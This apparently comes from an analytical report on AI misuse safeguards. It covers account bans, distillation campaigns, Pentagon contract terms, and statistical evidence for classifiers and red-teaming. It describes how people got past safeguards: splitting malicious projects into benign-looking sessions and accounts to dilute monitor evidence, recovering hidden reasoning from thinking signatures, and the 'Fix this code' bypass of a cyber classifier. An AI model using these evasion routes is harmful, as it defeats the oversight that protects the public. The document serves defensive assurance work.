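Whether a ban stops surveillance depends on whether the user needs the model to run the operation or only to build it. One operator in China used Claude to do the work of a team of analysts, compiling dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists and other religious figures. Without Claude, this operator would have to find another model or hire analysts. The Malian surveillance platform, by contrast, kept running on its own computers after the consultant who built it lost access to Claude.

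Two Iranian units used 16 Claude accounts to build tools for domestic surveillance. Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda but carried out many of the software requests. One unit released a Firefox extension that collected social media users' identities while posing as a prayer-times utility. Code that reads names from a web page is common and usually harmless, so API restrictions cannot easily stop someone from writing such a tool.

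Banning an account can prevent harm if the ban comes before the user finishes building a harmful tool. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial platform to profile social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. The platform was still at the pilot stage, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real people. For surveillance tools, comparing the time to ban with the time to completion is therefore more useful than counting the days an account stayed open.

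### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often do this with their own models, but providers forbid others from collecting answers at scale without permission. Anthropic attributes the largest campaign it has measured, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At its peak, more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or roughly 850 per account. Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to help train its Qwen models. It also attributes more than 23 million exchanges over the same three months to Moonshot, and more than 12 million over two weeks in July to DeepSeek. Beijing has rejected similar claims by US intelligence, according to The Next Web.

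A provider can learn very little from one request for help with a program, but much more from hundreds a day that all contain the same instruction to write out Claude's reasoning. Each exchange adds only a little to the copy of the model, so a quick ban can still prevent most of the copying. At its average rate, Alibaba would have missed about 50 million answers during a month without access. But Alibaba had a second pool of accounts ready, which is why Anthropic tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

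API design can make each answer less useful to someone copying the model. Claude's raw reasoning is especially valuable as training material, so Anthropic's API instead returns a "thinking signature", a reference that Anthropic's servers use to look up the reasoning in later requests. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved the signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full reasoning. As with logit bias and logprobs, customers combined permitted features in a way that the API's design did not prevent.

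Another lab, which Anthropic doesn't name, tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the lab then built a larger campaign on the ones that worked. If an API restriction fails against one technique in a thousand, a search of this size will find about a dozen that succeed.

A provider could limit each account's daily requests without having to judge their content. With a limit of 100 requests a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts at its peak instead of 3,500. But the limit would hamper legitimate companies whose software makes thousands of requests a day, unless the provider gave them a higher one.

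Copying a model can also undermine the safeguards against other harms. In Anthropic's research, a model distilled from a stronger one could gain dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the answers it was trained on contained little about those subjects. The copy does not inherit the original model's safeguards, and the original provider has no account to close when someone misuses it.

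### Harms assembled from harmless-looking requests

Users can hide a prohibited project by dividing it into pieces that each look permissible. An Iranian group used free Claude accounts spread across 16 single-operator organisations to build a phishing portal and malware. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, plainly malicious requests. Its safeguards were less consistent when the group split the project into ordinary web-development tasks across later, smaller sessions.

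The weapons cell in Yemen ran several instances of Claude at once, with one writing code, another reviewing it and a third doing research. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but missed others. After test-firing a guided rocket that apparently failed, the cell returned to Claude within hours to find out what had gone wrong. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built a simulation toolkit that worked offline without Claude.

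An invented example shows how much a monitor can gain by combining evidence from many requests. Suppose one customer in a million is building a weapon, and the monitor sees a customer send requests that a weapon builder is twice as likely as anyone else to send. After one request, the odds that this customer is building a weapon are about two in a million. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, each one doubles the odds, so 20 requests multiply them by 2²⁰, or about a million, and make them roughly even.

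If the customer spreads those 20 requests evenly over four accounts, each account shows only five, so its odds rise by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, to about 32 in a million. That is too low to justify a ban. If investigators link the accounts, the odds return to about even. In practice, the evidence builds up more slowly than this because requests are seldom independent. Someone who asks one question about rocket guidance will naturally ask another.

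If a provider has the stored history and linked accounts that monitoring requires, the monitor might lead investigators to ban an account, or it might tighten API restrictions on an account whose requests are beginning to form a pattern. Neither step helps if the pattern becomes clear only after the user has put all the pieces together.

### The Pentagon as a customer

The Pentagon is a known customer and has no need to open spare accounts or disguise its requests. Its work is mostly lawful but often secret, and its 2026 dispute with AI companies was about who decides which uses to forbid.

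In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts within 180 days. According to Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Anthropic, whose models already ran on classified networks, refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology. An unnamed source in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) said the Pentagon had offered terms that used some of Anthropic's own wording. Anthropic thought the terms would still let the department set the restrictions aside when it considered this necessary.

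OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that other AI labs have reduced or removed their guardrails and rely mainly on usage policies in national security work. OpenAI said it would instead run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety systems and involve staff with security clearances, which would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its limits.

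#### Autonomous weapons

OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an edge device, meaning a computer at the point of use, such as one inside a drone. Its contract does not cover such devices. Running the model only in a data centre enforces this limit technically, because a drone that has lost its connection cannot use the model, and the military cannot put the model on board without obtaining a copy of it.

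Keeping models in the cloud prevents only some uses in autonomous weapons. A cloud model could still choose targets and send instructions to a weapon that stays connected. Bloomberg notes that cloud networks can potentially run automated decision systems, although they are easier to control or cut off. OpenAI was already part of a team in a separate Pentagon competition, where its models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions for drone swarms. OpenAI said this complied with its usage policy.

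A cloud model can also help build a weapon that later works without it. The Russian freelancers whom Anthropic banned had used Claude to design drone software in which a small on-board model could select targets, including people, and order detonation without human approval. Cloud-only deployment would not have prevented this, but a classifier might have if it had detected the work.

The contract also prohibits less than OpenAI's stated limit does. OpenAI says it allows no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract's clause on these weapons forbids the system to direct them independently only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

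#### Domestic surveillance

Cloud-only deployment does not prevent surveillance, because analysts can use a cloud-hosted model to search and summarise records. OpenAI cites cloud deployment as a reason its models cannot power autonomous weapons, but for mass surveillance it relies on its safety systems, the contract and existing law.

OpenAI's claim that it can verify compliance is therefore more important here, and harder to support. A classifier may detect a request for profiles of thousands of Americans. It is much less likely to determine how the government obtained the records, whether a court approved the search, or whether a name belongs to an American. Staff with clearances could ask, but they would need access to the operation, not just the model. OpenAI can see more than Microsoft could when it reviewed the Israeli military's use of Azure without reading the customer's files, so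 it can detect some violations, but it cannot verify that there are none.

After a public backlash, OpenAI announced new contract language on 2 March stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The language also covers personal information bought from commercial sources. Tillipman, who specialises in government procurement law, objects to the word "intentionally" because analysts might produce information about particular Americans as a by-product of a broader task, and the Pentagon could argue that this was not intentional surveillance. The clause also begins "consistent with applicable laws", which Tillipman reads as leaving the interpretation to the government.

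The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. This part of the arrangement would be much easier to enforce. If OpenAI controls which agencies receive accounts, it can withhold them from the intelligence agencies without judging what any request is for. It would still need other methods to learn whether an approved office was passing results to an excluded one.

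#### Termination and the appeals ruling

OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government violated it. Tillipman replies that the prohibited use would already have happened by then. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money later. OpenAI has not said what kind of contract it signed, so its options are unclear.

The military would lose far more from termination than a scammer who has to open a new account, which helps satisfy the deterrence condition. But the threat works only if the provider can carry it out. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had become so dependent on Claude that the administration would use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. A provider that ended access would also lose a major customer and might face retaliation. For an institution like this, *p* has to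 mean the chance that the provider both detects a violation and ends access.

A lock avoids that delay, and Tillipman considers OpenAI's safety systems potentially its most meaningful protection. But a lock might block something the contract's "all lawful purposes" clause permits. Hegseth's January memo also called for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", which Tillipman thinks could cover technical safeguards as well as written terms. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees he hoped that having the best models would encourage the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

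The dispute over Anthropic concerned the same power to intervene. At a hearing in May, the Pentagon argued that Anthropic might cut off its technology at any time because of its views on AI safety, while Anthropic said it had no way to control its models after deployment (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)). If Anthropic was right, its limits in those settings depended on its contracts and its training of the models, which gives some support to OpenAI's remark about usage policies. But this does not show that Anthropic had removed any guardrails, and OpenAI offered no evidence that it had.

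On 25 September 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, with one judge dissenting. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the decision. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the defence secretary's responsibilities include balancing the risks of new technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The ruling allows the Pentagon to treat a provider's influence over its own model as a security risk. OpenAI's safeguards depend on that kind of influence, because a company that can update classifiers on a live service can also change what the service refuses.

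In August, the US District Court for the Northern District of California had reached a different result in a case about a separate designation under another law. Anthropic largely won that case on free-speech grounds, and the judge called the government's record "slim" (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Anthropic then asked the full appeals court in Washington to reconsider the September ruling, arguing that it exposed US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, Morse (2026) thought the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

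## What evidence a lock gives an assurance case

A provider that blocks a use through its API has to show other people that the lock works. This is fairly easy for an exact lock, which compares a value in the request or the account record with a rule. It is much harder for a probabilistic lock, because a classifier can be right thousands of times and still be wrong about the next request.

### Inspecting and testing an exact lock

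The preset-voice provider's narrow claim was that no customer can give its model a recording to copy. It could support this claim with a design document, the server's code, test results and a record of changes. The design document lists the fields the API is supposed to accept, but the engineers may have built something different. The code shows what they built, and tests show whether the servers are running it. The record of changes shows whether the code has changed since the reviewers read it.

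A reviewer who reads the code can see that the voice field accepts twelve names and rejects everything else, including any recording. Tests alone would not be enough to show this, because nobody can try every possible recording.

The PCAOB's audit standard, AS 2201, ranks tests of a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Asking staff about the control produces the least and is never sufficient by itself. Watching staff work produces more, inspecting documents produces more still, and performing the control again produces the most. For a lock, performing the control again means sending a forbidden request and checking that the server refuses it.

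A provider can often test every permitted setting too. Twelve voices, six audio formats and two models make 144 combinations, which a script could try in minutes. But twenty on/off options make 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. Testing every combination of any two options takes at most 760 requests (190 pairs with four combinations each).

Even that might have missed the logit bias leak, because every answer was valid and a tester has to know what a failure would look like to find it.

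### Why change control carries the argument

An exact lock, such as a program that compares a name with a list, needs few tests because unchanged software applies the same rule every time, while a clerk doing the same check may miss a name. AS 2201 therefore lets auditors use benchmarking for entirely automated controls. The auditor tests the control once to set a baseline, and in later years may conclude that it still works without repeating those tests, after verifying that it has not changed. The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective, and the auditor has to keep testing them.

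After the first audit, the main question is whether somebody could have altered the lock without anyone noticing. Useful evidence includes a list of who can edit the code, proof that a second person approves each edit, and a log of which version ran on which date. The evidence also has to cover any data the program reads, such as the table of rates in the PCAOB's example of a program that calculates interest. The preset-voice provider's list of voices is similar, because an employee could defeat the lock by adding a senator's voice to the list without changing the code.

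An unchanged lock can also stop working because something around it changes. In another PCAOB example, the designers of a control assumed that a file would contain only positive amounts, so the control fails once someone enters a negative one. The preset-voice provider might install a new speech model that is much better at impressions. The voice field would still accept only twelve names, but customers could get closer to a real person's voice.

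AS 2201 does not set how long a baseline lasts. Protiviti (2022), a consulting firm, described three years as the generally accepted interval and warned that some automated controls in high-risk areas such as revenue are unsuitable for benchmarking. Three years is far too long for most AI services. Anthropic, for example, replaced Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier within a month of launch and its biology classifier in August. The preset-voice provider could instead run its 144 requests and a set of forbidden ones before every release, at almost no cost.

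The audiobook publisher can send forbidden requests itself, but it cannot read the provider's code or change records. Companies that outsource part of their accounting have the same problem with their suppliers. Under AS 2201, a company's auditor may use a report by another auditor who has examined the supplier. That other auditor must have tested the supplier's controls, because a description of them is not evidence that they operate effectively. If a long time has passed since those tests, the company's auditor has to ask what has changed.

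AI providers could supply similar reports. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators, having earlier proposed that AI companies give them employee-like access. Evaluators with that access could inspect code and change logs that customers never see.

### What an exact lock leaves open

This evidence supports claims such as "customers cannot call this function here". An assurance case usually has to support a much stronger claim, that some harm will not occur. The table lists defeaters that can undermine the inference from the first claim to the second. An endpoint is an address to which customers' software sends one kind of request.

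| Defeater | Example | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Another endpoint | One of the provider's other interfaces accepts recordings | A full list of endpoints, with the same tests run on each |
| Another product | Grok's separate app still made images for free after X put them behind a paywall | Proof that the lock sits in the service that runs the model |
| A partner's cloud | Customers reach Fable 5 through Amazon, Google or Microsoft | Tests through each partner, plus its change records |
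| A wrongly granted entitlement | An attacker poses as a security researcher | A second check of a sample of approvals |
| A substitute method | A customer gets a preset voice to do an impression, or clones the voice with another company's product | Tests of how easily people can still cause the harm |

A provider controls its own endpoints and products, so it can list and test them all. It needs its partners' cooperation to do the same on their clouds. It cannot restrict other companies' products, so even a perfect lock supports only a claim about how much this provider contributes to the harm.

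An entitlement granted by mistake can undermine much of the other evidence. One mistaken approval for Mythos 5 gives the wrong people capabilities that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block. A case that relies on a list of approved organisations therefore needs evidence about how staff verify applicants, which inspecting the server cannot provide.

### How much a clean test proves

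Reading a classifier's code reveals very little about which requests it will block. The provider has to test it on sample requests and generalise from the results.

Suppose a tester picks *n* harmful requests independently and at random, and the classifier blocks them all. If its true failure rate is *f*, the chance of this clean result is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *f* that makes this chance 5%:

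(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives f ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.1%. A classifier with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of sets of 3,000 tests.

A failure rate of 0.1% sounds low, but an attacker can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

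The true failure rate may be far below 0.1%, which would put the risk far below 63%, but the tests don't rule out a risk that high. To rule out a risk above 5%, the provider would have to show that the failure rate is no more than about 0.005%, which takes about 58,000 tests without a failure.

Attackers also don't choose requests at random. They keep what works, vary it and share it. Suppose the classifier always fails on one odd phrasing, found in one in a million of the requests the tester samples from. A random sample of 3,000 would miss it 99.7% of the time, but an attacker who learned the phrasing would succeed on every try. The 3/n bound is therefore much better evidence about ordinary rule-breakers than about determined attackers.

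To test against determined attackers, the provider needs a red team that searches for weaknesses as they would. Providers often measure this work in hours, which allows a similar calculation. If jailbreaks turn up at a steady average rate, 1,000 hours without one gives an upper bound of about three per 1,000 hours. A hundred equally skilled attackers, each working 40 hours a week, would put in 4,000 hours in the first week and, at the upper bound, find about twelve jailbreaks. Real searches are less regular, but the example shows why a clean red-team result can be weak evidence when a popular model attracts much more effort from attackers.

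### Red teaming before Fable 5's launch

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the 9 June launch post, reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing in a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for flaws they find, produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic uses this term for any method that lets someone use the model as though it had no safeguards. The post also reports that outside organisations had not found one for long agentic tasks, but that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

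Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. The model complied with none of the harmful ones, even when the partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

That last result covers known techniques and single messages, so it is weak evidence about new techniques or attacks that unfold over a conversation. Anthropic doesn't give the number of requests, so readers can't calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. Zero failures in 300 random requests would put the bound at 1%, and zero in 30,000 would put it at 0.01%.

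Bounty participants actively looked for weaknesses, but the main result concerns only universal jailbreaks and would be the same however many narrower ones they had found. The UK institute's progress also suggests that a longer test might have produced a different result. An earlier bounty on a previous generation of Anthropic's classifiers found one universal jailbreak.

Anthropic said it was probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and its aim for Fable 5 was to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. The red-team results support the claim that jailbreaks are slow and costly, but they don't cover whether Anthropic could detect and stop them in time.

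Testers and providers may also disagree about what counts as a failure. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. A provider that decides what counts as a failure only after seeing an attack can keep its failure count at zero, so an assurance case should define failure before testing starts.

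### "Fix this code"

On the Thursday evening after the launch, Amazon called administration officials about a report on how its researchers had bypassed the safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites sources who said the researchers had reached capabilities that posed a national security threat. The government issued its order against the two models the day after the call. Kahn (2026) reported that the technique was essentially the three words "Fix this code".

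In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the company's founder, Katie Moussouris, describes the research paper, which Anthropic had privately shown her. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused when they asked it to review the code for security issues. They then asked it to fix the code, and through several manual steps turned its output into scripts that tested the patches. According to Anthropic, in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

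The safeguards had responded differently to two requests that could yield much the same information. Moussouris argues that nobody can meaningfully fix this behaviour, because defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair. If she is right, the bypass casts doubt on both the test result and the assumption that a classifier can block the search for vulnerabilities while allowing their repair.

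Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models, and several, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit demonstration could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Alex Stamos, a security expert who had spoken to technical staff involved in the dispute, also said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models.

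The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable 5 that an attacker couldn't have got elsewhere. That finding will last, because the older models will not become less capable. But the comparison does not show what the technique could have produced on harder code. A flaw that Haiku 4.5 can exploit is too easy a test to show how much more Fable 5 can do. A more informative test would have applied "fix this code" to software with flaws that only the strongest models can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capabilities unique to its Mythos-class models, but doesn't report a test of that kind.

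### The repair and the government's tests

Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. It does not publish the number of tests or how much the wording varied between them. If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, a user would have about a 50% chance of getting through at least once in 69 attempts.

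The bigger limitation is that the 99% figure covers only one technique, so it does not apply when somebody gets the same help another way. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt at a fix would only make the model less useful to defenders. Anthropic did block the technique, but the extra false positives support her warning about the effect on defenders.

The repair also made the earlier evidence out of date. The bug bounty tested the classifiers that Fable 5 launched with, and since 1 July the model has used a different cybersecurity classifier. The new classifier probably catches most of what the old one did, but retraining can change how a classifier labels requests unrelated to the repair. The provider therefore has to run the tests again, whereas a reviewer could check a change to an exact lock by comparing the two versions of its code.

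Older results can still help if newer tests connect them to the current version. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards are meant to withstand persistent attempts to misuse models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its report on them combines large-scale red teaming of earlier classifiers with automated tests and red teaming of the versions about to launch. The report also assesses how effectively Anthropic responds to new jailbreaks, which matters because the company expects somebody to break the lock.

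The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". The Miami Herald reports that CAISI approved the new safeguards before the government lifted its restrictions, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model.

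Testing by a government body is stronger evidence than a company's tests of its own product. But CAISI's verdict comes without a failure rate or a description of the tests, so it can't be used to calculate the chance of a successful attack. It also applies equally to the old and new safeguards, so it isn't evidence that the repair improved them. Like the other test results, it covers the versions CAISI tested, and Anthropic has said its classifiers may change in response to feedback.

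### A draft scale for jailbreaks

Amazon and Anthropic agreed that researchers had got past the safeguards. The dispute was over how much it mattered, and the industry had no common way to decide. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it had worked with partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores for four things:

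- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many targets or kinds of attack it works for.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can find or obtain the technique.

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak exploits a basic ability of the model that would take a long time to fix. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

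The "Fix this code" bypass would score high on discoverability because the press has published it. But if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the bypass adds almost no capability, and a score of zero for capability gain would put it at CJS-0 however easy it is to find. The rating therefore depends almost entirely on that comparison, which relied on easy flaws.

A rating can also go out of date while the model stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would provide no capability gain today, because every scanner detects the flaw. A rating could also rise if a technique that unlocks little in one model works on a more capable successor. An assurance case that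 cites a rating should therefore give the rating's date, the model version and the tools used for comparison.

The scale rates only jailbreaks already found, so it cannot indicate how many remain. Anthropic now invites researchers to submit suspected cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. A low number of submissions would be much better evidence that few remain if Anthropic also published how many people had looked and for how long.

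## What evidence bans and threat reports give an assurance case

A provider that relies on bans can publish how many accounts it closed and describe some of the people who held them. Both kinds of evidence cover only the violators it caught. The open-cloning provider claims that customers who clone voices without consent lose access before they do serious harm, and whether that is true also depends on the violators it missed.

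### Why a ban count doesn't measure safety

The number of accounts a provider bans in some period is

B = V × d + M

where *V* is the number of violating accounts, *d* is the detection rate and *M* is the number of innocent accounts the provider bans by mistake. The provider knows *B* and can estimate *M* by rechecking a sample of its bans. But it can't work out *d* without knowing *V*, and very different combinations produce the same count. A provider that made 1,000 correct bans may have faced 1,100 violating accounts and caught 91% of them, or faced 10,000 and caught 10%. It missed 100 accounts in one case and 9,000 in the other.

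A change in the number of bans is no easier to interpret than the number itself. This table starts with 10,000 violating accounts and shows three ways the number of bans could double.

| What changed | Violating accounts | Detection rate | Correct bans | Harmful accounts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| Misuse doubled | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 18,000 |
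| Detection doubled | 10,000 | 20% | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| A new rule banned use from some countries | 20,000, half of them harmless | 10% | 2,000 | 9,000 |

Any mixture of these causes could lie behind the jump in Anthropic's bans in early 2026.

Banning people faster can also raise the number of bans. If each account lasts 14 days and one person needs a day to return after each ban, the provider bans that person about 24 times a year. If the provider halves the life of each account to seven days, it bans the same person about 46 times a year, but that person still has access 88% of the time.

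A low count can be just as misleading. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers were not protecting the platforms where outside contractors test and rate its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging, so reviewers received no flags from these platforms, no matter what the contractors asked for.

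### The 832 accounts

A provider can learn more by studying what the owners of banned accounts did. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques kept by the non-profit MITRE. They also gave each actor a risk score from 0 to 100.

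The score is the sum of points for the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that working malware would still score highly even without evidence that anyone had used it. They acknowledge that the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

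The share of actors rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The way accounts entered the study makes it hard to tell whether attackers using AI were becoming more dangerous. Anthropic had to notice an account, through its automated safeguards or an investigation, and then ban it. Guru and colleagues then kept only the accounts with enough detail to match to ATT&CK. A change at any of these stages could alter the mix of actors in the study.

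An invented example shows how large the effect can be. In each half of the year, 2,000 low-risk and 1,000 higher-risk actors misuse a model. In the first half, the provider catches 10% of both groups, or 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk accounts, so 33% of the accounts it catches are higher risk. In the second, it gets better at detecting serious attacks and catches 25% of the higher-risk group, or 250 accounts, along with the same 200 low-risk ones. The higher-risk share rises to 56%, even though the attackers have not changed.

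Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic's safety classifiers help find the accounts and also contribute to the scores, so an improved classifier could bring more dangerous actors into the study and raise the scores of those already in it.

Use of AI to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing, which usually comes earlier in an attack, fell by 8.6%. The median actor used 16 techniques in each half of the year, which is some evidence that the change was real. If investigators had simply begun to see more of each actor's work, that number would probably have risen. But a detector that had improved mainly at spotting activity inside networks would produce the same pattern, because it would find different actors rather than more techniques per actor.

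Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, fairly describes the increase as "consistent with" AI raising the threat level of attackers. Guru and colleagues go further by listing growth in the number of actors among their key findings, but a selected set of bans cannot establish how many attackers there are or whether that number is growing.

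The study supports claims that a kind of misuse has happened at least once. Of the 832 accounts, 560 used AI to develop malware and 54 used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network), so at least that many accounts have done each. An assurance case that assumed nobody would use Claude for lateral movement would therefore be wrong, even if the 54 are unrepresentative. But the study doesn't show that lateral movement makes up 6.5% of cyber misuse, because the 832 accounts were selected and may not represent all attackers.

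### Planted accounts

To estimate its detection rate, a provider needs a group of violators that it did not find through its usual detection. The simplest way to get one is to have staff or contractors open accounts and behave like scammers or hackers, without telling the people who review alerts. The provider then knows how many violators are in the group and can count how many it bans.

If a provider plants 50 test accounts that break its rules and bans 30 within a month, its detection rate for such accounts is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 74%. The provider also knows when each violation began, so it can calculate the time to ban, which readers of threat reports can rarely do. It can repeat the exercise after changing a classifier to see whether detection has improved.

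Planted requests can also uncover basic faults. Sending one forbidden biology request on each of Anthropic's contractor platforms and checking that the alert arrived would probably have exposed the missing logs on the first day.

The main weakness is that testers imitate offences they know about. A contractor pretending to run a romance scam may use cruder language than an experienced scammer, and a new account may look suspicious just because it has no history. Both would make the detection rate look too high. Planted accounts also have no real victims, so nobody complains about them and no messaging company sends a tip. A provider that relies heavily on tips may do better against real scammers than its test suggests.

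### A random sample of traffic

A provider can estimate its total number of violators by reviewing the activity of a random sample of accounts, chosen regardless of whether anything has flagged them. This method doesn't require testers to pose as violators.

When violations are rare, a provider must review many accounts to estimate its detection rate precisely. If 10,000 of a service's 10 million active accounts (0.1%) break the rules, a random sample of 10,000 accounts would contain about ten violators. From those ten, the provider could say with 95% confidence only that the total was between about 4,800 and 18,400. If it had correctly banned 1,000 accounts, its detection rate would be between about 5% and 21%.

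*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, has dealt with a similar problem. Each day, Pinterest estimates what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. A random sample would contain too few violations, so the system gives items with many views or a high risk score a better chance of selection. It then weights each selected item by the inverse of that chance, which removes the bias from unequal selection. Every item has at least a small chance of selection, even if its risk score is low.

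Sampling high-scoring accounts at a higher rate makes the estimate more precise, but it helps least with well-hidden violators, whom a provider most needs to count. In the invented service, suppose a risk model gives high scores to 100,000 accounts, which include 8,000 of the 10,000 violators. Reviewers check 5,000 of these accounts and 5,000 of the other 9.9 million. They will find about 400 violators in the high-scoring group, enough for a good estimate, but only about one in the other group. Each violator found in the other group adds nearly 2,000 to the estimated total, so the number of well-hidden violators remains very uncertain.

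Reading thousands of histories takes a lot of work, and Pinterest gives most of it to a language model. Dobi and colleagues report that this cut the cost by more than a factor of ten and the time by about a factor of 15, with decisions of similar quality. It also introduces labelling errors, which matter a great deal when violations are rare. If the model catches a share *r* of violations and wrongly flags a share *f* of innocent items, the measured rate is

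measured rate = r × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)

With a true rate of 0.1%, *r* = 90% and *f* = 0.1%, the measured rate is about 0.19%, nearly double the truth. Solving the equation for the true rate corrects this:

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

The correction works only if the provider knows *f* very accurately. If it believed *f* was 0.15%, it would estimate the true rate at about 0.04%, less than half the real figure. A provider with a few hundred flagged accounts can have people read them all to remove the false alarms, but it still needs to estimate how many violations the model missed.

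Pinterest's estimates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports. This supports sampling, because a platform relying on reports alone would have had a poor idea of how much harmful content people were seeing.

An AI provider has a harder job than Pinterest because reviewers can often judge an image or a post by looking at it, whereas an attack may be spread over many ordinary-looking requests. The provider therefore has to sample whole account histories, and linked accounts where it can. The estimate excludes customers with zero data retention agreements. Reading the conversations of randomly chosen customers is also a serious intrusion, since almost all of them have done nothing wrong.

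After Anthropic discovered the gap on its contractor platforms, it conducted a review that shows both the value and the limits of retrospective evidence. Claude Sonnet 5 checked every message that people had sent in the affected period and flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

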